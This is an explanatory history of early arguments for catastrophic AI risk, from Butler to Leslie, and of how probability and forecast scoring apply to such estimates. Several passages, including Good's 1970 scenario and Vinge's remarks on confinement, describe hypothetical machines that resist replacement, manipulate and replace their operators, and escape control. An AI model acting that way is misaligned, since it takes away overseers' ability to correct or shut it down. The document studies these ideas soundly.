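# Early arguments for catastrophic risk from AI and how they handled uncertainty

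## What has to be estimated, and how an estimate can be checked

Since the 1860s, a few writers have argued that machines might displace or destroy humanity. For nearly all of that time, nobody had a machine on which to test the idea, so the writers had to guess whether such machines would come, when, and how much humanity could lose. People still disagree about whether evidence can correct such guesses.

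In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine with at least the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor, and science would then advance explosively. Good wrote, "My guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978."

The guess contains two claims, that someone will build the machine and that it will happen by about 1978. A warning requires two more, that the machine will escape its makers' control and that they will lose a great deal when it does. Good made neither of these further claims. His robots "would take their orders from people", and the troubles he foresaw were overpopulation and unemployment. Three decades later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made all four claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He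 expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He also thought it "intrinsically impractical" to confine such an intelligence.

Since a person can accept some of these claims and reject others, a single figure for "the risk from machines" hides a lot. Suppose that two people both put 80% on somebody building the machine this century, and both think that a machine out of control would kill everyone with a probability of 25%. They differ only over control: one gives the machine an even chance of escaping, the other 5%. Multiplied through, the first person's estimate of extinction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. The second person's is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 1%. (The numbers are invented, but a tenfold disagreement that comes from one step is easy to produce in this way.)

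The claims also differ in how anyone could check them. Anyone can check a predicted date by waiting, and 1978 passed without Good's machine. Nobody can observe whether such a machine would escape control until it, or something sufficiently like it, exists. The size of the loss is even harder to check.

### A probability for something that happens once

The first person's 10% is hard to interpret as the kind of probability used in insurance or gambling, which usually rests on a count. *Frequency probability* is the share of cases in which an event happens, within some set of cases called the reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains why this definition breaks down for single events. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 100% of the time or never, however fair or biased it is. The answer also depends on the reference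 class. In the entry's example, a man's probability of living to 80 changes depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or perhaps philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who held a strict frequency view, accepted this consequence and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", "when it refers to a single person, has no meaning ...".

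The first arrival of a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at all intellectual work, can happen only once, so there are no earlier cases to count. One could count new technologies instead, or encounters between stronger and weaker societies, but these classes would give very different answers, and counting cases doesn't show which class to use.

That leaves *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. The usual way to measure it is with a bet. If someone would be equally happy to buy or sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, their probability for the event is 10%. This method is flawed for the end of the world, because nobody could collect the winnings. The encyclopedia mentions a man who placed a bet in Britain during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if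 the world had ended. To avoid this problem, some philosophers ask only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

A writer's figure for the probability of disaster is a degree of belief, even if the world does have some physical tendency towards disaster, because nobody has an instrument that measures such a tendency. Karl Popper and others called physical tendencies of this kind *propensities*. A radium atom's tendency to decay is an example, and some of them applied the idea to single events. Critics answer that nobody can test a statement about a tendency that shows itself only once.

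Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. A punter might put 30% on one horse winning, 20% on another, and only 40% on one or the other winning. A bookmaker can then sell him the two separate £1 bets for 30p and 20p and buy the combined bet from him for 40p. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, and the bookmaker keeps 10p. Philosophers call this set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the standard rules. One way to check extinction estimates without waiting for the outcome is therefore to test whether they are consistent. Somebody who puts 10% on extinction by machines and 8% on extinction from all causes has made a mistake.

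Consistency is a weak check, though, because a person can be consistent and still be 99.9% sure of something absurd. Many defenders of subjective probability therefore also want beliefs to be checked against the world, and the scoring of forecasts, described below, is one attempt to do this.

### The size of the loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it would not be an existential disaster by this definition because humanity could eventually recover.

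Bostrom was explicit that the probabilities involved are subjective. His example is the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, so in one sense there was never any danger. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people deciding about the test could not yet rule out that outcome. An estimate of this sort can therefore be reasonable when someone makes it, even if the event was never going to happen, so the absence of a disaster does not show that it was unreasonable to fear one.

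To compare risks of different sizes, writers use *expected value*, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to an expected 800 million deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. These figures help people weigh the risk against other uses of money and effort, and for that purpose the difference between 10% and 1% is large. They are not forecasts of a death toll, because this simple calculation assumes that either everybody dies or nobody does.

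### How evidence moves an estimate

If evidence is to settle the matter between the two people, they need a rule for changing their minds. The standard one is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. (A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1.) It reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis against its rival before a new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

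Suppose a car won't start because of either a flat battery or a broken starter motor. The driver knows from experience that the battery is three times as likely, so the prior odds are 3 to 1. She then tries the headlights, and they shine brightly. Say this happens one time in ten when the battery is flat and nine times in ten when the starter is broken. The likelihood ratio for the battery is then 1/9. Multiplying 3 by 1/9 gives 1/3, so the odds on the battery are now 1 to 3, and its probability has dropped from 75% to 25%.

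The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the probability of H given E equals P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E). Dividing this by the same expression for the rival hypothesis cancels P(E).

Two features of the rule matter for long-range warnings. First, no evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new evidence if any turned up. Second, an observation that both sides expected equally has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it changes neither side's estimate, however striking it looks.

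Good's missed date can be used to estimate how far his confidence should have fallen. He called it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling that would keep it from going far beyond ours. We can guess that he meant odds of 3:1, and that he gave the machine an even chance of arriving by 1978 if there was no ceiling. The machine would then have a one-half probability of missing that date if there is no ceiling, whereas it would be certain to miss it if there is one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, which lowers the odds from 3:1 to 3:2, so his confidence that there is no ceiling should have fallen from 75% to 60%. A missed date is thus limited evidence against the claim that the machine will ever come, though it is stronger evidence if the forecaster was surer of the date.

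### Scoring forecasts

Bayes' rule governs how a person should revise a belief, but it does not show whether the person's beliefs were any good to begin with. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a test in 1926, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He said that if somebody habitually infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

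*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Each forecast is a subjective probability for a single day, but anyone can check a large number of them by counting how often it rained.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good score must also reward telling wet days from dry ones. Weather services were the first to need such a score. Writing from the U.S. Weather Bureau, Glenn W. Brier noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued over verification for more than half a century, largely because they could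 not agree on a "scale of goodness".

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as (1/N) Σ (f − o)², where f is each forecast, o its outcome and N the number of events. Lower is better. Someone who gave 92% to an event that happened and 34% to one that did not scores (0.08² + 0.34²) ÷ 2, or 0.061. Forecasting 50% for every event scores 0.25. The forecaster who said "30%" every day averages 0.21, and one who always predicted the weather correctly and with certainty would score 0.

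We can apply the score to the two people who put extinction at 10% and 1%, or to any two forecasters who give those probabilities to a single event.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If the event does not happen, the scores differ by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest forecast always gets the best score after a non-event, whether or not it was sensible. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored better than either of these, and 0% would have scored best. So although the second score is a hundred times better than the first, that does not show that the second forecast was more sensible.

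Bayes' rule gives a similar result. Suppose an onlooker starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the right figure was 10% and that it was 1%. A non-event has a probability of 0.90 under the first and 0.99 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 11, and the onlooker's probability for the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 48%. It would take around 24 independent non-events on similar questions to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower figure, but a single occurrence would shift them tenfold towards the higher one. Insurers and weather forecasters can work with probabilities this low because they have thousands of cases, including some in which the event occurs.

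### An outcome that nobody can score

Extinction can happen at most once, and it would leave nobody to score the forecast, so nobody can ever use the right-hand column of the table. Anyone who scores an extinction forecast will do so when extinction has not happened. A direct comparison would therefore always favour the 1% forecaster over the 10% forecaster, even if 10% had been the better estimate. Bostrom wrote of managing such risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." The remark applies just as well to estimating them.

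Survival so far may also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bostrom points out that even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, anyone able to consider the question will be on a planet where life survived. They would see a long record of survival whether the danger had been great or small. How far to push this reasoning is unsettled, and Bostrom himself called the field "methodologically very complex". An Alignment Forum entry titled *existential risk* states more firmly that the probability of a past existential catastrophe, given that we are here, is always zero, and so "indirect estimates have to be used". That is right for extinction but too strong for the other half of Bostrom's definition, because a permanent collapse could leave people alive who knew that something had gone wrong.

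These estimates can only be checked indirectly, by testing something else and reasoning from the result. One way is to score the same forecasters on questions that settle within months, and assume that their skill carries over to a question about the end of the century. Another is to find an earlier event that is more probable if disaster is coming than if it is not. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at 10% and another at 1%, and both agree in advance that some kind of disobedience in weaker machines is three times as probable in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. If they then see that disobedience, the first should move to 25% and the second to about 3%. Both estimates rise, but they remain far apart. The factor of three is also their own judgement, because nobody can compare how often weaker machines disobey in doomed worlds and in safe ones.

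## Warnings from Butler to Vinge, 1863 to 1993

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler published the essay "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote that people were making machines more powerful every day and giving them an ability to regulate themselves that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He forecast that "we shall find ourselves the inferior race" (quoted in lukeprog 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI).

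Butler expressed no doubt that machines would come to dominate humans. He wrote that the time "will come", though only "in the course of ages", and he wanted people to destroy every machine at once. He based his prediction on a trend in the machines around him and an analogy with the evolution of animals. The trend was real, but it was weak evidence, because anyone who expected machines to remain useful tools would have expected it too. Since he allowed for ages, machines' failure to take over by any particular year could not count against his prediction. His remedy meant giving up everything that machinery produced, so it made sense only for someone close to certain.

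The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in 1951, when the first computers were running. He thought it "probable" that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he concluded that people should expect them to take control "at some stage". He applied "probable" only to the overtaking, and he gave no separate argument there for why cleverer machines would end up in charge. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing allowed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if people kept control this way, he thought, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

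By 1960 there were machines that could beat the people who had programmed them, at least at draughts. Wiener (1960) explained how in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. (Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines.) A simple program scored each possible move on factors such as the pieces it gained and the mobility it allowed, then played the highest-scoring move. A learning program also reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weights of these factors to fit what had separated wins from losses. After some hours of play and training it could defeat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

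Wiener argued that a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, if it acted faster than they could follow in pursuit of a goal they had stated badly. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, Wiener thought it "more than likely" that the machine would win on points at the cost of everything else, including national survival.

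He also had an answer to Turing's power switch. To turn a machine off in time, people have to know that something is going wrong. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his legs are.

Wiener's "more than likely" is conditional on somebody building such a machine and scoring it wrongly, and he did not estimate the probability of that. He was also careful about dates. Some of his friends had forecast when a machine would play master chess, but Wiener, "not being a chess expert", declined to do so. Beating an amateur at draughts is very different from destroying a country, but people could test the part of his argument about speed and badly stated goals on a small machine, which they could not do with anything in Butler or Turing.

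### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a former codebreaker under Turing at Bletchley Park, described the mechanism that most later warnings use. He had been assessing the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, for IBM. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

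The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to Good's idea ten years earlier. In lectures that lukeprog quotes, he argued that automata below a critical level of complexity could build only automata simpler than themselves, while above that level the process could "become explosive", with each automaton producing more complex ones. In Good's version, intelligence drives the process because the machines design their successors.

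The version people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is only three sentences long, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
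4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 follows if a better machine is possible. Humans designed the first machine, so a designer better than any human should be able to improve on it, unless it is already close to the best that anyone could build with the parts and money available. Good had worried about such a limit in his 1962 essay, where he wrote that a brain with too many neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as overgrown companies do, and that this might even be why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a larger head would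 be top-heavy. He also passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on small artificial neural networks could be very misleading about large ones.

Step 4 needs improvements that continue and do not shrink too quickly. If each machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, ability grows without limit. But if the gain halves each time because the easy improvements go first, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ability never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

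By "explosive" Good meant far faster than progress had ever been in any science. If every generation of machines brings a 10% gain and takes two years, ability doubles in about fifteen years, which is too slow to count as explosive. But if each machine also halves the time needed to produce the next, any number of generations will fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Good's conclusion therefore depends on thinking being the slow part of the work. If the machines have to wait for factories and experiments, the time per generation will stop falling. Good did not estimate the gain per generation or how long each generation would take.

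In 1962 Good saw that a selfish machine might not design a better one to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He treated the machine's self-interest as an obstacle to progress and seems not to have seen it as a danger in that discussion, although a machine that resists replacement might resist other instructions too.

None of this can begin until somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. His 1962 sketch makes a similar argument. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that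 of a small lizard, but matching the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Presumably the last step is so cheap because Newton's brain was built much like anyone else's. That similarity is reasonable evidence about brains, but much weaker evidence about machines that nobody had designed yet.

Under the proviso in step 5, people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. The machine's advice is useful only if the machine is already docile enough to give it honestly, so the proviso assumes much of the control it is supposed to provide. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people almost always leave out the proviso when they quote the passage. For instance, organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, ends the passage just before the proviso.

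### How sure Good was

Good was much surer of the explosion than of the machine that would start it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but introduced his guess of 1978 for the machine with "For what it is worth". In working out what the project would take, he mostly considered hardware. He estimated that the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He thought he might have overestimated the cost, because electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons.

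*Irving John (Jack) Good*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society, quotes another speculation of his from 1962. Good thought circuits would reach ten billion pulses a second by 1978, and that a machine of a million units might then be large enough to model the cortex. Each unit would replace ten thousand neurons, which could work only because a fast unit can do the jobs of many slow neurons in turn. But counting components does not show how long it will take to learn how to organise them. Good doubted that programming would be enough, and suggested a partly random network that people would train like a baby.

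He admitted that his expectations might be wrong, and that people might then have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. For science, his fallback was to breed human geniuses. Still, he thought it "odds on" that machines would not be limited in this way.

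By 1965 Good had replaced the date with a period and a probability. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century *and* that it would be the last invention people need make. For this joint claim to be more than 50% probable, each part must be more than 50% probable, and if the parts were independent and equally probable, each would need to be above about 71%. But Good expected the machine to cause an intelligence explosion, so he did not treat the parts as independent. Nearly all of his doubt must therefore have been about whether the machine would be built in time.

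It is less clear whether he also meant the proviso about docility to apply to this sentence. If he did, he was giving a probability of more than 50% to a machine being built by 2000 and staying under control, which leaves less than 50% for one being built by then and escaping control. None of his other published estimates comes as close to setting an upper limit on the risk, and his wording may have implied this one by accident.

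In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but his argument no longer depended on that. He argued that even if the chance of its arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to entertain the possibility. Later writers turned this into a formal argument about small chances of huge losses. Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Such an association would cost little, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might still think it worth funding, whereas Butler would have needed to be far more certain to justify destroying every machine.

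In the same article Good explained why he did not trust the off switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, he wrote, and suggest that their employers pay them well and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace the operators with robots, then have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians. His story shows that a switch is not always enough, and it is more specific than anything in Turing. But it does not show how often a switch would fail, and Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on.

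Good thought some outcomes were worse than human extinction. If machines without consciousness replaced people, he reasoned, the world would carry on in a complicated way with nobody there to be interested in it. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He thought many human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, were worse because their utility was negative. On that valuation, the loss from extinction depends on how good human life would otherwise have been.

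### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes this to mean that only better thinking could save humanity from its many looming problems, such as the nuclear arms race and pollution. On that reading, delay was also dangerous, although Good put no probability on humanity failing without the machine.

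According to Barrat, Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat quotes a line in which Good "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". Good thought international competition would make a takeover by the machines impossible to prevent, and he compared people to lemmings.

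The evidence for this reversal is thin. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, first told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind, and then gave him a copy of the biography. The story comes from that one unpublished document, which reached the public through Pendleton and Barrat.

Other records neither confirm nor contradict it. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Good contains nothing similar. A curriculum vitae by Good (2004) lists the award but no change of mind, which few people would include in a CV. In 2005 Virginia Tech, his university, reissued the 1965 paper with "survival" still in its opening sentence, as one would expect of a reprint. Barrat does make small mistakes, such as placing Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, where the IEEE Computer Society has Hut 8. Such mistakes matter less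 here because he had the document in front of him and quoted it at length. The passage's remark that man will probably construct the machine "in his own image" also comes word for word from the 1965 paper, which is consistent with Good having written the passage. The report is probably true, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

If it is true, Good's list of possible outcomes had changed less than the swap of words suggests, since he had already written of extermination in 1959. But he had given up a hope about politics. In 1962 he imagined that American and Russian machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join into one machine, which the United Nations would control. By 1998 he expected competition between countries to make control impossible. He named no new evidence about machines, and he expressed his revised view tentatively, with the word "suspects".

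### A meeting and a poll, 1972

Two years after Good said that it was not too early to think about the dangers, a group of his colleagues met to address threats to humanity from their own field. The ten prominent men, from machine intelligence research and related industries, gathered in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. They put off any action until the technology was further along, on the grounds that it was "too early" to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to worries about research funding.

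One of the ten was Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh, who had worked with Good at Bletchley Park. His 1973 *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports 67 respondents. They were split about evenly on whether machines would match human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years or later. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes, so a typical respondent was much more cautious than Good had been ten years earlier. However, the poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have ticked 50.

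The poll also covered the risk of a takeover by machines. About as many respondents called it negligible as called it substantial, and far fewer chose "overwhelming". This is good evidence that the worry extended beyond novelists and a few eccentric mathematicians, but poor evidence of how large anyone thought the risk was, because "substantial" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. It is also unclear how the pollsters chose the respondents, or even whether Michie ran the poll himself. The respondents knew more than most people about computers, but they had a professional interest in the field's success and reputation.

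Not everyone who expected very capable machines feared them. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum from the files of the American computer scientist John McCarthy, forecast machines that would ultimately do any intellectual task that humans can, faster and more reliably. It also maintained that people could keep such machines from getting out of hand if they wanted to. Whether people would want to, and would manage to agree on it, is a separate question, and Good reportedly despaired over it.

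### Moravec's gamble and Vinge's range

The roboticist Hans Moravec acknowledged the danger in 1988 and recommended building intelligent machines anyway. In a passage from his book *Mind Children*, quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that such machines "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he thought humanity had very little choice. Sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve or an asteroid would hit the earth, and a larger and more competent culture could deal with more of these dangers. Since larger disasters happen less often, he argued, a culture that grew fast enough had "a finite chance of surviving forever".

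The mathematics behind this is sound. If the risk of destruction is 1% in every century, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it falls towards zero as the centuries go on. If the risk instead falls as the culture grows, from 1/4 in the first century to 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which is exactly one half.

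A high risk now can be worth taking if it reduces later risks quickly enough. Moravec's argument therefore depends on how large the risk from machines is compared with the risks they would remove, and he estimated neither in the passage. Some of the dangers he mentioned are also very slow. The expansion of the sun, for example, is billions of years away, so it is not a reason to hurry.

In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge said he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged a complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid ambiguity, he said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range of dates where Good had guessed a single year. He called the event the Singularity, the point after which existing models of the future no longer apply.

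Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons did far more than people assumed, and that computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, it makes up a factor of a thousand in about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion in about fifty. Counting from 1993, hardware would match the brain in about 2008 on the first estimate and 2043 on the second, so the higher estimate for neurons would be enough by itself to put the date outside Vinge's range. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts.

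Vinge wrote that if the Singularity could happen, it would, even if every government feared it. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to rules built into the machine, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour. He thought that Good had recognised the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences", since such a machine would be no more a tool for humans than humans are tools for rabbits.

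Vinge was much less definite about the outcome than his line about the end of the human era suggests. He called physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. He also imagined a world that kept minds of roughly human ability as components in larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing. He did not say how probable he thought any of this was.

### No figure for catastrophe, and one test

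The others did not give a probability of catastrophe either. This is surprising in Good's case, because he had published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1950 and described it as the first book on subjective probability. He said "odds on" about a ceiling and "more probable than not" about an ultraintelligent machine being built in the twentieth century, but he mentioned extermination only as a possibility. Without a figure, readers could not tell whether he and Vinge disagreed about the danger or had only described it differently, or how much a new observation should change either man's mind.

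Most of the writers also did not say what would show that they were wrong. Good came fairly close, because he described what machines would be like if there was a ceiling. But he set no time limit, so someone who saw a machine write uninspired poetry could conclude either that it had reached the ceiling or that it was still improving.

Vinge did better than this. He listed signs that the Singularity was approaching, including automation of higher and higher-level jobs and a faster spread of new ideas. These are weak evidence, since ordinary progress in computing would produce them too. But he also tried to imagine what people would see if the Singularity was never going to happen, perhaps because neurons were far more powerful than most people believed, or because the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off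 in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and people would have powerful computers that never "woke up".

That prediction could be tested by a set date, and hardware went on improving after it. How much this should have helped Vinge's case depends on how firmly he meant the prediction. If hardware was certain to level off in a world without a Singularity, then its failure to do so proves that the Singularity is coming, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from faster chips. If hardware had a 50% chance of levelling off in such a world, and no chance in a world heading for a Singularity, the likelihood ratio is 2, and someone who began at 50% should have moved to about 67%. This applies only to whether superhuman machines will come, and Vinge proposed no comparable test of what they would do to people.

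## The first probabilities of human extinction, 1996 to 2004

In 1996 John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, put a probability on human extinction, which Good and Vinge had not done. His book *The End of the World* surveyed the possible causes. He felt inclined to say that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves 30% for extinction from all causes together.

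Machines played a small part in this. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell's review of Leslie's book in Times Higher Education, lists 23 dangers from the book, including nuclear war, asteroids, an unwillingness to rear children and "disasters connected with computers". Leslie (1996) explained these computer disasters in *The end is nigh*. Computers helped to control nuclear weapons, and they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He also noted that several AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced everybody. Leslie disagreed, because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living. He gave only one sentence to the idea that computers might themselves start working to replace everybody.

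In the same article he said he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate", and then raised it to 40% because of an idea called the Doomsday argument. The article came out in February, and the book, which was due in March, gave the risk as 30%.

Bracewell complained that Leslie had not combined the separate risks mathematically. Leslie's reason was that the total cannot exceed 100%, but this is a problem only if you add the risks. The usual method is to multiply the chances of surviving each danger. For example, ten independent dangers of 3% each leave a survival chance of 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the total risk is about 26%. If Leslie had done this, readers could have seen how much of his 30% came from machines.

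### The Doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and Leslie first described it in print in 1989. Under the argument, a person's place in the order of human births is evidence about how many people there will ever be.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives a simple version of the argument. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity either dies out soon, after 200 billion births, or lasts much longer and reaches 200 trillion. Suppose also that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Your chance of being the 60 billionth is then 1 in 200 billion if humanity dies out soon and 1 in 200 trillion if it lasts longer. The likelihood ratio in favour of early extinction is therefore 1,000.

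Someone who began with a 1% probability of early doom had odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. A prior of 5% would rise to about 98%. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the whole effect comes from dividing by the total population and does not depend on the end of history being special.

Leslie did not apply the full factor to his own estimate. Raising it from 5% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 13. He may have held back partly because he thought the argument much weaker if the future is not yet determined, presumably because the total number of humans would then not be settled. He still thought in *Risking human extinction* (1999) that humans might well have a good chance of surviving five centuries.

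In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a different version of the doomsday argument that needs no prior. If you come across something at a random moment, there is a 95% chance that it is in the middle 95% of its lifetime. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so Gott concluded with 95% confidence that it will last at least 5,100 more years but less than 7.8 million. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) objects that this ignores everything else a person knows. For example, someone with a truck full of explosives and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how long it will last.

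Leslie's version does use priors, so that objection doesn't apply to it. Another objection, from Olum, is that a long future contains more people and so gives you a greater chance of existing at all. He asks the reader to imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On Leslie's reasoning, you should now be 99% sure of heads. Olum replies that before you looked at the number you should have been 99% sure of tails, because a hundred times as many people would exist, and that the room number then brings you back to 50%. In the same way, the long future's larger population multiplies its odds by 1,000, which exactly cancels the Doomsday factor and leaves the 1% prior unchanged.

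Olum's assumption cancels the Doomsday argument, but anyone who accepts it should also be nearly certain, merely because they exist, that the universe contains an enormous number of people. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of the assumption, treats it as an attempt to avoid the Doomsday argument's counterintuitive consequences.

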